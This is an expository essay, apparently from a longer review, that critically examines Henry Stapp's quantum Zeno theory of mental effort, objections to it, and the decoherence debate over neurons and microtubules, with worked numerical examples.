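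Here (ΔE)² = ⟨H²⟩ − ⟨H⟩² measures the spread in the system's energy. At first, then, the probability of having left ψ grows with the square of the time. Halving the interval between questions cuts the loss in each interval to a quarter. There are twice as many intervals, so the total loss falls by half. For n questions spread evenly over a time T, the probability that every answer is "yes" is

pₙ ≈ [1 − (ΔE)²T²/(ħ²n²)]ⁿ ≈ 1 − (ΔE)²T²/(ħ²n)

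This approaches 1 as n increases. The questions have to come early, while the loss is still proportional to the square of the time. If it were proportional to the time itself, halving the interval would leave the total loss unchanged, and asking more often would have no effect.

As an example, suppose a magnetic field turns an electron's spin from "up" to "down". After the spin has turned through an angle θ, the probability of finding it "up" is cos²(θ/2). An experimenter who checks only once, at the end, never finds it up. If the experimenter instead checks ten times at equal intervals, the spin turns only 18 degrees between checks, and the chance of "up" at each check is cos²(9°), or 0.976. The chance of finding it up all ten times is 0.976¹⁰, or about 0.78.

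| Checks | Turn between checks | Chance of "up" at each check | Chance of "up" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90° | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 18° | 0.976 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.8° | 0.9998 | 0.98 |

Every answer here obeys the Born rule, and the effect remains after averaging over the answers. If the experimenter makes ten checks and ignores the first nine answers, the tenth is still "up" about 80 per cent of the time. Stapp needs an effect like this because he concedes that the random answers usually cancel the effect of the questions.

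Physicists have demonstrated the slowing in the laboratory. Stapp cites an experiment, reported in 1990, in which Wayne Itano and colleagues used pulses of light to check trapped ions. Nobody had to attend to the ions between pulses, so the effect doesn't require consciousness. Stapp himself adds that conscious intentions put questions of this kind to the brain, and that effort makes the questions more frequent.

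### Holding a template

In *Physicalism Versus Quantum Mechanics*, Stapp takes a template to be a set of oscillations of the electromagnetic field in separate regions of the brain, all at the same frequency and in step. Electrical activity in the brain rises and falls many times a second, so a template can hardly be a fixed state, and the questions change from moment to moment. Each question is whether the oscillations have reached the point they would have reached by then in the action the person learned. If outside influences disturb the oscillations only slightly between questions, the derivation still applies, with the energy operator for the disturbance in place of H. If the questions are frequent enough, the brain is then very likely to follow the learned sequence.

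The questions are so precise that a "yes" is very unlikely. Stapp represents each oscillation by a quasi-classical state, the quantum state closest to a definite classical motion. He argues that heat hardly affects a large oscillation, as with the pendulum of a grandfather clock. But a "yes" requires the oscillator to be in one particular quasi-classical state, and these states are extremely narrow. At body temperature, an oscillator running at 40 cycles a second has a thermal energy of about 160 billion quanta. The chance of finding it in any one quasi-classical state is therefore at most about one in 160 billion, and the chance for a whole template is lower still because it involves many regions. A "yes" would be much more likely if the question accepted a large range of similar oscillations, but Stapp would then have to work out how often a person must ask it, because the derivation above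 is for a single state.

In the equation Stapp derived in 2000, the Zeno effect of rapid questions also suppresses transitions from "no" to "yes" as much as from "yes" to "no". A person whose first answer was "no" would therefore keep the template out of the brain by trying harder. Stapp deals with this in *Quantum Interactive Dualism* by supposing that a "yes" the person evaluates positively leads to a quick repetition of the question, so that the rate of questioning depends on the answer.

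An experimenter who finds the electron pointing down can wait for the field to turn it up again, and only then start checking rapidly. The electron will then spend most of its time pointing up, although each result still has its ordinary probability. A mind that adjusted its rate of checking in this way could favour one outcome over another without breaking the Born rule. Eccles's account can't avoid breaking the rule this way, because in it the intention changes the odds directly.

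The person may have to ask questions at a very high rate. Suppose a template would otherwise disappear within 25 milliseconds, one cycle at 40 cycles a second, in the same way as the electron turns over. To keep it with a probability of 0.98, the person must ask 100 questions in that time, or 4,000 a second. A template that lasted a second by itself would need only 100 a second. Stapp describes the questions as events in the stream of consciousness, but nobody is aware of having thousands of separate experiences each second, so he would have to suppose that a long run of them feels like one continuous effort.

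### What chooses the question and sets the rate?

Stapp gives no law for how a question is chosen. In 2000 he declined to speculate about "how the evaluation that lies behind this choice is carried out" and left it to future research. His 1999 account, in which an intention supplies a later question, describes the sequence in words but contains no equation. He says more effort means more questions per second, up to some limit, but he gives no formula connecting the two and doesn't explain why a person makes more effort on one occasion than on another.

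Schwartz and colleagues defend the omission by noting that physicists ordinarily treat the experimenter's choice of what to measure as an input to the calculation. This makes the theory usable, but an engineer designing a car also treats the driver's steering as an input, even though the driver's brain obeys the laws of physics.

They also argue that nobody could trace the choice to a cause in the brain, because that would require knowing the positions and velocities of particles such as calcium ions more exactly than the uncertainty principle allows. If they are right, the choice cannot be predicted from the brain's physical state. But a choice that happened by pure chance would be just as unpredictable, so the argument gives no reason to credit the choice to a mind.

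Stapp suggests that animals able to hold useful templates in place by effort would survive better than those that could not, and that natural selection would spread the ability. This explains why the ability might become common once it existed, but not how a feeling of effort changes the timing of events in a brain.

If the physical state of the brain determines the rate, physics alone explains what effort achieves, but if nothing determines it, effort is a matter of chance. Stapp therefore needs the rate to depend on a person's reasons and feelings in some regular way that the physical state does not settle. Schwartz and colleagues briefly suggest that a mechanical rule might determine which thought a person has first, and that the felt quality of that thought might then influence how quickly it recurs. They do not develop this into a testable proposal.

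### What is the world made of?

Stapp takes his view of matter from Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum theory, who thought of the quantum state as a set of objective tendencies, or "potentia", for events to occur. On this view, the spread-out state of a calcium ion represents tendencies for various events rather than a smeared-out object, and only the events, which are the collapses, actually exist.

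Stapp takes his view of experience from the psychologist William James, who wrote that our acquaintance with reality grows by "buds or drops of perception", which come whole or not at all. This suits Stapp's theory, in which every question has a yes-or-no answer. James also held that the thoughts themselves are the thinkers, so Stapp treats the self as a slowly changing part of the stream of experience, with no separate owner behind it. A single drop can still contain several components, some older than others, which is how one thought can compare an earlier moment with a later one. Stapp compares these components to the columns of a marching band, several of which are in front of the viewing stand at once.

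In the 1920s, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead combined similar ideas, holding that reality consists of events, each with a physical pole and a mental pole. Stapp used the same terms in 1999. In his account, one line of causes runs through the physical tendencies and another runs from an earlier intention to a later act of attention. The two lines meet in the physical and mental poles of the next event.

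If events of this kind make up the world, some of them must have occurred before there were people. In *Quantum Ontology and Mind-Matter Synthesis*, Stapp (1998) proposes that nature consists of "knowings, and other things of the same kind". A year later he acknowledged that there was no evidence of collapses without human knowledge, but thought it unlikely that our species has such a special role. He suggested that simpler events, which tend to produce events like themselves, could have occurred before life began. He has also conceded that it would be virtually impossible to test experimentally whether some other large system acts as an agent.

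Stapp has given several answers to whether his view is dualist. In 1998 he wrote that the theory dissolves the dualism of mind and matter, or at least radically transforms it, because the quantum state describes knowings from the outset. Schwartz and colleagues call their model of the person "essentially dualistic". In 2006 Stapp compared the theory to Descartes's interactive dualism, except that the laws of physics now specify part of the connection. In 2008 he rejected Descartes's immaterial souls and described a dual-aspect theory, in which one event has both an experienced side and a physical side.

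The philosopher Jaegwon Kim has suggested that dual-aspect theories are only variants of property dualism and so have the same difficulty explaining how mental states cause anything. Kim assumes that the twitch of a finger has a full physical cause, so a pain can contribute nothing to it. Stapp denies this assumption. In his theory, a Process 1 event comes between the pain and the twitch, and no known physical law determines that event.

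Stapp's reply to Kim keeps him close to interactive dualism, though he doesn't posit souls. He treats the experienced and physical sides of an event as distinct, and says the experienced side sets the timing of later events, which changes what the brain does. If the physical side determined the timing, he could drop the dualism, but effort would lose the independent influence that the dualism was meant to explain.

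## Does the psychology of attention and will support Stapp?

Nobody has measured how often a person puts questions to their own brain, so the evidence that effort controls this rate has to be indirect. Schwartz and colleagues look for it in psychiatry, brain imaging and laboratory studies of attention.

### Therapy and brain scans

The psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz treats obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which unwanted thoughts drive people to repeat acts such as washing their hands. His patients learn to see the urge as a symptom and turn their attention to something else. In a 1996 study, his team scanned nine patients before and after about ten weeks of treatment and combined the results with those of nine earlier patients. In those who improved, metabolism fell in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Activity in the circuit linking the caudate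 to the frontal cortex also changed.

Schwartz and colleagues reject describing this as the brain changing itself, because the patients attend to their thoughts and feelings, not to the caudate nucleus. But a person learning to juggle attends to the balls, and practice still changes the motor cortex by ordinary means. A 1992 study, on which Schwartz also worked, found a similar fall in caudate activity in patients who responded to the drug fluoxetine, so the fall isn't a specific sign of mental effort.

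Kevin Ochsner's group scanned 15 women in 2002 while they looked at disturbing pictures. On some trials the women attended to their feelings, and on others they reinterpreted the picture so that it no longer upset them. Reinterpretation raised activity in the prefrontal cortex and lowered it in the amygdala, which is involved in fear. On Stapp's theory, the effort to reinterpret holds a template in the prefrontal cortex through the quantum Zeno effect, and the template suppresses the emotional response. The ordinary account of top-down control predicts the same scans, because on that account the instruction sets off firing in the prefrontal cortex, the cells there keep one another active, and their signals reduce activity in the amygdala.

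Schwartz and colleagues object that the ordinary account does not explain how the sound of an instruction becomes a feeling of understanding it. Stapp's theory doesn't either. It assigns an operator to each experience but doesn't explain why the corresponding pattern of brain activity feels as it does. Schwartz and colleagues also argue that patients do better if they believe in the power of effort. That may be true, but a belief can help people without being correct. An identity theorist can also tell patients that effort works, because on that view effort is a brain process with effects of its own.

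### One decision at a time

The psychologist Harold Pashler reviewed many attention experiments in a 1998 book. In a typical one, a volunteer presses a key to show whether a tone is high or low and, a fraction of a second later, names a letter on a screen. The closer together the tone and the letter, the longer the volunteer takes to name the letter. People can take in both at once but seem to choose their responses one at a time, even when one response uses the hand and the other the voice. Pashler calls this a central bottleneck. In another experiment, people took an intelligence test while responding with a foot to a rapid series of tones, and their scores fell from an adult level to that of an eight-year-old.

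Schwartz and colleagues say the bottleneck follows automatically from Stapp's theory, because conscious choices form a single sequence of quantum events. They add that a classical brain could easily have run the two tasks at the same time. But a classical brain could just as easily have a single stage that both tasks must pass through.

The queue also doesn't follow from the quantum theory. One yes-or-no question can cover two actions at once, such as "Is the hand pressing and the voice answering?" Separate questions could also alternate. If a template needs 4,000 questions a second, as in the earlier example, sharing them equally between two tasks leaves 2,000 for each. The chance of keeping either template for one cycle falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. Performance on both tasks should then get slightly worse, with neither task delayed.

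Schwartz and colleagues do rely on sharing to explain another of Pashler's findings, that mental work reduces the force a person can exert with a muscle. They say the force should be roughly proportional to the capacity devoted to it, but the Zeno formula gives no such proportion, as the same figures show. To fit the data on capacity, they also have to assume a limit on how many effortful events a person can produce each second, and they do not derive that limit from quantum mechanics.

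All these findings concern what people do when they try harder, and trying harder changes the brain on the ordinary account too. A better test would disturb a pattern of brain activity while someone was trying to hold it, for example with a magnetic pulse to the scalp. If feedback between neurons maintains the pattern, more effort could strengthen the feedback and bring the pattern back sooner. Repeated quantum questions can only slow a change, so once the pulse had removed the pattern and the answer was "no", faster questions would tend to keep it away. If effort made patterns last longer but never helped them return, that would count in Stapp's favour, whereas a faster return would point to feedback.

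In *The Autumn of the Patriarchs*, a review of Stapp's last book, O Nualláin (2017) objects to treating all mental life like a scientist's controlled observation. He allows that quantum effects may matter in attention, but notes that classical computer models describe much of human thought. Pashler's data fit that more modest position at least as well as they fit Stapp's.

### Do the two halves of the theory conflict?

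The philosopher David Bourget (2004), in *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind*, argues that Stapp cannot keep both his account of consciousness and his account of free will. On Stapp's account of consciousness, each experience corresponds to the brain state that a collapse leaves behind. Intentions are experiences, so they correspond to brain states too. On his account of free will, intentions set the timing of later collapses. Anyone who knew the correspondence could therefore predict the timing from brain states alone, without considering the will. Stapp rejected classical physics because it made the will superfluous in the same way.

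Predicting an event from one thing doesn't rule out another thing as its cause, just as a timetable predicts when a train will arrive without moving the train. Stapp could say that the intention causes the event and the brain state merely reveals the intention. But if the two always occur together, no experiment could show which of them sets the timing, and his theory would have no advantage over one that mentions only the brain.

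In his reply, *Quantum leaps in the philosophy of mind* (2004), Stapp says he answers each of Bourget's objections and maintains that a psychophysical process must supplement the Schrödinger equation. In their 2005 paper, Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard suggest a more specific answer, that the choice of question might depend on earlier acts of knowing as well as on the present state of the brain. This avoids the conflict only if an earlier experience can affect a choice without leaving a sufficient trace in the brain. They give no example of such an experience.

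### Waiting for the right answer

Bourget's most concrete objection concerns a person who decides to lift a little finger. On Stapp's theory, the person's brain drifts between "lift" and "don't lift", and each question the person poses gets a random answer. The person's will can hold an answer in place but cannot choose it, so the person has to keep asking until the desired answer comes up.

The will has little time for repeated attempts. In experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, people who moved whenever they felt like it reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before their muscles contracted. After corrections, Libet put the time left for a conscious choice at about 100 milliseconds. Other experiments suggest that two simple events must be 20 to 50 milliseconds apart for people to experience them as separate. Bourget concludes that there is time for two to five attempts.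 If each succeeds half the time, all of them fail between 3 per cent (½⁵) and 25 per cent (½²) of the time. People would then often find a finger doing the opposite of what they had just decided, which doesn't happen to healthy people.

Stapp could reply that the odds are usually better than even. If the brain favours "lift" by nine to one, two attempts will both fail only 1 per cent of the time, and five will almost never all fail. But with odds like these, the brain has nearly determined the outcome before the will takes part.

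Stapp could also deny that every question is a separate conscious experience. In *Retrocausal Effects as a Consequence of Orthodox Quantum Mechanics* (2011), he accepts that some of these events are subconscious, which would allow many more of them. But asking faster doesn't help a person find the right answer, because rapid questions preserve a "no" as well as a "yes". The person has to ask slowly until a "yes" comes, then quickly to hold it.

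The turning electron shows how far apart the two rates must be. Suppose it turns 90 degrees in 50 milliseconds, so that a question every 50 milliseconds gets a random answer. If the questions come every 20 milliseconds, it turns 36 degrees between them, and the answer stays the same about 90 per cent of the time. The chance that it stays the same five times in a row, over 100 milliseconds, is 61 per cent, and over a second it is below 1 per cent. Bourget therefore doubts that any simple system could give random answers at one of these rates and stay nearly still at the other.

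If the brain drifted much faster, turning through 90 degrees every millisecond, the will could make 100 independent attempts in the time available and would almost never fail. Holding the answer for a second with a probability of 0.98 would then take about 30 million questions. Weakness of will that comes from not getting the right answer in time would also be almost impossible. In ordinary life, people fail to do what they have resolved mainly when motives conflict, as when someone on a diet wants chocolate. Neither a slow drift nor a fast one explains why failures occur mainly in those cases.

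### Does one measurement make one experience?

A person at a concert sees the violinist and hears the violin in a single experience. Stapp thinks classical physics cannot explain this unity, because it describes everything in terms of separate local interactions. A quantum measurement can collapse the state of a large region in one event, and he takes the extent of the collapse in the brain to be the extent of the experience.

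Bourget objects that the collapse extends too far. A brain is entangled with the air around it, so an event that collapses the brain's state also affects the air, which is not part of anyone's experience. It also affects brain processes that people are unaware of. For example, someone may give up trying to remember a word and have it come to mind a few seconds later, after an unnoticed search. Stapp therefore replaces the classical problem of how separate local events make up one experience with the problem of why so little of one enormous event is experienced.

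Stapp can answer part of this by distinguishing what a question is about from everything its answer affects. When Alice measures her electron, Bob's changes too, but her question is only about hers. The boundary of an experience would then be the boundary of the operator P(E). However, Stapp has to know what belongs to the experience before he can write down P(E), so the operator does not explain why those things belong together.

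Pashler found that the bottleneck was as strong in patients whose cerebral hemispheres had been surgically disconnected as in anyone else. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that this is because P acts across both hemispheres. Yet these patients often cannot say whether a picture on their left matches one on their right, so even if P does act across both hemispheres, that is not enough to unify what the patients see. The connections that remain below the cortex offer a more ordinary explanation of the shared bottleneck.

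### Is an unexplained choice a free one?

*Mind, Unspecified*, a commentary on Stapp's article *Quantum Interactive Dualism*, similarly objects that he describes the choosing mind only in everyday psychological terms. A gap in the laws of physics leaves as much room for a random choice as for a free one. The philosophers McCall and Lowe discuss an argument in which Alice repeatedly faces the same decision, whether to lie or tell the truth, with everything before it unchanged. If she lies in about half the replays, her decision looks like a matter of chance.

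McCall and Lowe think the argument puts the indeterminism in the wrong place, and they distinguish single undetermined events from undetermined processes of deciding. Stapp might reply similarly, since he leaves nature's answers to chance and places Alice's freedom in the questions she asks. But the replay argument applies to her questions too. If she tries hard in half the replays and gives up in the rest, with the same thoughts and feelings beforehand, the difference in effort is as much a matter of luck as the difference in outcome was.

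Bourget points out that Stapp counts a cause as external to the will only if it lies outside conscious experience. On that definition, a choice fully determined by Alice's own thoughts and feelings could still be free. This view of freedom is reasonable, and many philosophers who accept determinism hold something close to it without needing quantum mechanics. Stapp needs quantum mechanics because he denies that thoughts and feelings could have effects in a classical brain. His theory of free will therefore depends on that denial, and the unexplained choice of question contributes nothing by itself.

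### Biased answers

Stapp's first theory of free will was much closer to Eccles's, and according to Bourget, Stapp described it in 1993 as a more detailed form of Eccles's idea. In this theory, the brain enters a superposition of large patterns of activity, and a conscious act selects one of them. Bourget notes that this has the flaw Cucu described, since under the Born rule people would sometimes perform actions they had not chosen. By 1999 Stapp held that the will influences which questions are asked rather than which answers occur.

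Stapp returned to the subject of nature's answers after Bem reported that people could apparently anticipate where a computer would later place an erotic picture. His 2011 paper starts from the principle of sufficient reason, which says that nothing happens without a reason. He concludes that nature's answers must have reasons too, and proposes that two of these are to promote pleasant experiences and prevent unpleasant ones. In his "semi-orthodox" theory of 2015, as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nature's choices are "not actually random" but biased by what observers value.

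Stapp explains Bem's result by supposing that nature favours pleasant experiences, not that the volunteer sees the future. The volunteer picks a screen, and a random device then places the picture. Just before the volunteer looks, the quantum state contains two equally weighted alternatives: the picture is on the chosen screen, or it is elsewhere and the volunteer will see a blank. This bias would make the first, more pleasant alternative occur in, say, 53 trials out of 100. The device's record always agrees with what the volunteer sees, so it would also show the picture on the chosen screen 53 times, as though the volunteer had known where it would be.

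Stapp also has to explain why physicists ordinarily find no bias. He argues that they don't know which outcomes nature favours, so they should average over all the possibilities. Every possible preference counts equally in that average, so the preferences cancel and the Born rule returns. But averaging only describes what a physicist who doesn't know nature's preference should expect, and it cannot remove a real preference from the data. If nature favours pleasant experiences, pleasant results should occur more often than the Born rule predicts wherever a quantum event decides between pleasant and unpleasant ones. The photon experiment by Maier and colleagues tested almost exactly this and found no effect.

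Bem's results have not held up either. In a large preregistered repetition of the erotic-picture experiment, published by Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues in 2023, volunteers were right 49.89 per cent of the time. In 2012, a team led by Jeff Galak repeated two of Bem's memory experiments in seven studies with 3,289 people and found no effect. Stapp had declined to judge the evidence. *Apparent Retrocausation as a Consequence of Orthodox Quantum Mechanics* (2011), another version of his argument, says its scientific value depends on whether such experiments "stand the test of time". He later proposed a test in which other people would see the random device's output before the picture was placed. He expected this to make Bem's effect disappear, but the test would be informative only if the effect appeared reliably without those observers.

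By 2017 Stapp was also using the bias to explain ordinary action, without the Zeno effect. In his account, a person asks a question whose "yes" they value, and nature tends to answer "yes". This could solve Bourget's problem of waiting for the right answer only if the bias were very strong. With a bias as small as the one Bem reported, the chance that every attempt to lift a finger would fail is about 22 per cent for two attempts and 2 per cent for five. For a single question to be enough 999 times in a thousand, nature would have to answer "yes" 99.9 per cent of the time.

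Stapp thereby accepts the kind of bias for which he had criticised Eccles. In the 2011 paper, he himself shows that this bias would let an observer send a message to a distant laboratory by choosing between a question with a biased answer and one without. Eccles holds that the intention itself raises the odds, and Stapp that nature raises them in favour of what the person values, but both theories violate the Born rule.

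## Does decoherence remove quantum effects from thought?

Eccles and Stapp both need the brain to contain alternatives that quantum theory leaves open. A common objection is that brains are so warm and wet that decoherence, the loss of interference between alternatives, happens too fast for quantum effects to matter. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly decoherence happens in a neuron.

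### A million sodium ions

Tegmark imagined a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 0.07 volts negative relative to the outside. When it fires, sodium ions rush in through the membrane and bring the inside to about 0.03 volts positive. The number of ions this takes is

N = πdLf ε₀(U₁ − U₀) / qh

Here d and L are the diameter and length of the axon (the neuron's output fibre), f is the uninsulated fraction of its surface, h is the thickness of the membrane, U₁ − U₀ is the change in voltage, q is the charge of an ion and ε₀ is the electric constant. Tegmark took an axon 10 micrometres wide and 10 centimetres long, with a thousandth of its surface bare and a membrane 8 nanometres thick. N is then about two million, which he rounded to a million. In the superposition, each of these ions is both inside and outside the cell, at positions roughly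 10 nanometres apart.

Anything that reveals where one ion is will destroy the interference. At body temperature, a water molecule's quantum wavelength is about 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision with one locates an ion about 300 times more precisely than is needed to destroy the superposition. An ion collides nσv times a second, where n is the density of the particles around it, σ is the target area it presents to them and v is their speed. With N ions, the first collision comes N times sooner. Ions also exert electrical forces on their neighbours, so the neighbours move differently depending on which side of the membrane an ion is on.

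Tegmark derived a formula for each effect, and another for microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells.

| Superposition | Disturbance | Formula for its lifetime | Result (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Collisions with ions | √(m(kT)³) / (N g² q⁴ n) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Neuron | Collisions with water | √(mkT) / (N g q p n) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Neuron | Pull of nearby ions | √(mkT) / (N g q² n h) | 10⁻¹⁹ |
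| Microtubule | Pull of the nearest ion | D²√(mkT) / (N g q²) | 10⁻¹³ |

In these formulas, m is the mass of an ion, kT is the thermal energy, g is the constant in Coulomb's law of electric force, p measures how unevenly charge is spread over a water molecule, and D is the microtubule's diameter. The symbol n counts water molecules in the row for water and ions in the rows above and below it. N is the number of elementary charges in the microtubule's superposition, about a thousand.

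Neural processes take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times longer than any of these decoherence times. Tegmark calls a system classical if its superpositions disappear long before it changes much in other ways. He suspects that people who expected the brain to protect superpositions had confused decoherence with the loss of energy, which is far slower for large objects. For example, a grain of dust in water loses its speed only after a great many collisions, although the first one is enough to reveal its position.

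The figure of 10⁻²⁰ seconds is hard to take literally, since light travels only 3 picometres in that time, a small fraction of an atom's width. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The ions take a large part of a millisecond to cross the membrane, and Tegmark estimates that even a single ion in two places at once decoheres in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so a coherent superposition of firing and not firing never has time to form.

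As with the electron's spin, decoherence doesn't select a result. The brain is "classical" only in the sense that nobody could observe interference between a neuron firing and not firing, and its future may still be undetermined. Tegmark himself favours the many-worlds interpretation, in which the neuron both fires and doesn't, in separate branches.

### The dispute over microtubules

Tegmark's calculation for microtubules was aimed at a theory by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. Penrose argues that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, and he looks for it in the collapse of the quantum state. He proposes that gravity causes collapse. A mass in two places at once would curve spacetime in two different ways, and he thinks such a superposition ends by itself after a time of about

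t = ħ / E

where E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, whose building blocks, proteins called tubulins, would each be in a superposition of two shapes. The theory is known as orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

Hameroff defended the microtubule proposal with two physicists, Hagan and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*. They estimate that a superposition of a billion tubulins, spread over about a thousand neurons, would collapse after half a second, so it would have to avoid decoherence for that long. They agree with Tegmark that superpositions of a neuron both firing and not firing are unlikely, but say no current theory needs them.

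Their main complaint is that Tegmark analysed the wrong superposition. He considered a kink, a travelling disturbance with a charge of about 940 electrons, in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR the tubulins stay where they are, and their atomic nuclei are displaced by only about the width of a nucleus, some ten million times less. Hagan and colleagues also point out that charged particles in the cell gather round a tubulin and cancel most of its pull beyond a nanometre. They therefore treat it as a dipole, an object with its positive and negative charges slightly separated, and obtain

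τ = ε a⁴√(mkT) / (3g q p s)

Here a is the distance to the nearest ion, p is now the tubulin's dipole moment, s is the displacement, and ε, which they set at 10, accounts for how much the surrounding material weakens electric forces. This gives a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They add that a gel of the protein actin could surround the microtubules and use energy from the cell's metabolism to keep the water around them ordered, and that this would extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

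They are right that Tegmark analysed a different model, but they put the dipole moment of one tubulin into the formula, and the theory requires a billion tubulins. In Tegmark's formulas, the lifetime is inversely proportional to the number of charges involved. If the same held for tubulins, 10⁻⁴ seconds would become 10⁻¹³, and the theory would depend entirely on the shielding. A displacement of a few femtometres is also about ten thousand times smaller than the distance heat moves an atom in a protein, so it is hard to see how the cell could respond to it.

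They also object that, in Tegmark's formula, superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, which is the opposite of what physicists observe. This happens because Tegmark was deliberately cautious and assumed that the position of each surrounding ion was as certain as the uncertainty principle allows at that temperature, which makes decoherence as slow as possible. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how long superpositions last in a warm brain and was never meant to describe cooling. In the revised formula, superpositions also last longer as the temperature rises.

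In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, though they reject Tegmark's broader case against quantum brains. They suggest keeping a quantum theory of the brain but replacing gravitational collapse with decoherence. But decoherence doesn't select a result, so it can't do what Penrose wanted collapse to do.

Experiments since then have found quantum effects in microtubules, but not the ones the theory requires. Gassab and colleagues describe measurements in which energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres along microtubules, further than classical models predicted. They also describe evidence of superradiance, in which many molecules share the energy of absorbed light and emit it together. More than 100,000 units of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules may take part after absorbing ultraviolet light. This could protect cells from ultraviolet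 damage, but it is different from a billion proteins being in a superposition of shapes. Newer versions of Orch OR rely on electrical excitations instead of shapes, which brings them closer to these experiments. The 10⁻⁴-second estimate is less relevant to these versions because it assumed displaced nuclei.

A recent review, *Quantum theories of consciousness*, cites an experiment in which a quantum state in a microtubule lasted 10⁻⁸ seconds, and gives 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds as a reasonable range. For gravity to cause a collapse within 10⁻⁸ seconds, the superposition would need 50 million times as many tubulins as the one that lasts half a second. With the same number of tubulins per neuron, it would span about 50 billion neurons, more than half of those in a human brain.

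The collapse itself is also unconfirmed. An experiment by Sandro Donadi and colleagues ruled out a related model by the physicist Lajos Diósi, in which collapsing matter emits radiation. Penrose's version predicts no such radiation, so the experiment does not rule it out.

### A trillionth of a second at the synapse

Beck and Eccles's tunnelling model requires far less coherence than Penrose and Hameroff's model. In it, a particle with about the mass of an electron crosses a barrier inside a molecule, and the quantum part of the process takes about 10⁻¹² seconds. Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for a single ion doesn't apply directly, because it assumes an ion in water, in a superposition of two positions 10 nanometres apart.

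His formula for the pull of a nearby ion gives a better comparison. If one electron is in a superposition of two places 1 nanometre apart and the nearest ion is 2 nanometres away, the superposition lasts about 4 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, or about 4 × 10⁻¹² seconds if the surrounding protein weakens the pull tenfold. Both times are close to what the model requires. Protein vibrations would shorten them, but tunnelling doesn't require long-lasting coherence. In mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, electrons tunnel up to 1.4 nanometres between clusters of atoms at body temperature.

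Decoherence after the crossing does not undermine Beck and Eccles's account, which needs only an event with two possible results and a definite probability for each. Their main difficulty, with or without decoherence, is explaining how an intention could change that probability.

### Can attention compete with the environment?

Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper with the same title as Tegmark's. Tegmark had cited Stapp's earlier work for the view that the surroundings might hardly affect some neural processes. Stapp now said that his theory assumes strong decoherence and that the quantum Zeno effect survives it. He also noted that decoherence leaves all the alternatives in place, so something else must select the one a person experiences. He is right about this if collapse occurs, but it doesn't follow that a conscious choice of question affects what happens next.

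Stapp derives the Zeno effect mathematically in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* (2000). He considers a person who repeatedly puts the question P to a brain in state S. He shows that if the questions come fast enough, PHP in effect replaces the energy operator H in the Schrödinger equation, so the state can change within the "yes" part but can't leave it. The derivation works equally well if S is a mixture, so Stapp concludes that decoherence doesn't weaken the effect.

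The derivation accounts for the decoherence that has already produced the mixture, but not for the effect of the surroundings between questions. Collisions soon make the probability of having left the "yes" part grow in proportion to time rather than time squared, and the Zeno effect then fails.

Georgiev (2014), in *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain*, modelled the brain as a single electron in the voltage sensor of an ion channel. The electron can tunnel between three positions, or wells. When it is isolated from its surroundings, frequent checks of its position often keep it in the first well. In one run it stayed there for 19 checks, with about a 93 per cent chance of staying at each check.

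Georgiev then added surroundings that measure the electron's energy instead of its position. After each decoherence time, an electron that started in the first well had a 3/8 chance of still being there, a 1/4 chance of being in the middle well and a 3/8 chance of being in the far one. These chances were the same however often the mind had checked in between. The chance of finding the electron in the first well 23 times in a row is about one in six billion.

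The simulation assumes that the surroundings act completely and instantly, so no rate of questioning could prevent their effect. Real collisions take time, so fast enough questions could in principle interrupt them. But the questions would have to come more than about 10¹³ times a second, which is billions of times the rate of 4,000 a second needed to hold a pattern for one cycle in the earlier example.

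Georgiev also proved that measuring a system and then averaging over the outcomes can never lower its von Neumann entropy, −Tr(S ln S), where S is scaled to have trace 1. This entropy is zero for a fully specified quantum state and larger for a mixture. He infers that, when there is decoherence, mental effort can only speed up the loss of the state it is meant to hold.

The theorem is correct, but it isn't enough to support that inference. In the earlier example, a magnetic field turns an electron from "up" to "down". Checking the electron ten times raises its final chance of being "up" from zero to 80 per cent, and also raises its final entropy from zero to about 0.50. So questions can help to hold a state even when they increase the entropy. The theorem also doesn't cover a person who asks faster after a "yes" than after a "no", as Stapp supposes people do.

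Stapp had accepted a simpler version of the theorem in reply to an earlier paper by Georgiev. According to Georgiev, Stapp objected that a two-state system was too simple to represent a brain, that the analysis left out collapse, and that the mind doesn't have to slow decoherence to use the Zeno effect. The new theorem answers the first objection because it holds for any number of states. Leaving out collapse doesn't change the average results if the timing of the questions is fixed in advance.

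Stapp's remaining objection is correct when the mind and the surroundings measure the same thing, but the mind's questions are then redundant, because Process 1 changes nothing if the surroundings have already removed the interference between "yes" and "no". If a person asks 4,000 questions a second and the brain's surroundings effectively make the same measurement 10¹³ times a second, the person adds less than one part in a billion to the rate of measurement.

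In his later model, Stapp argues that decoherence, like heat, hardly disturbs a large electrical oscillation. That is true of the oscillation's overall motion, but not of the extremely narrow quantum state that his questions are about. If the oscillation exchanges its 160 billion quanta of thermal energy with the rest of the brain in a tenth of a second, and there are 4,000 questions a second, about 400 million quanta pass each way between one question and the next. The oscillation may look much the same afterwards, but it will almost certainly have left the narrow state.

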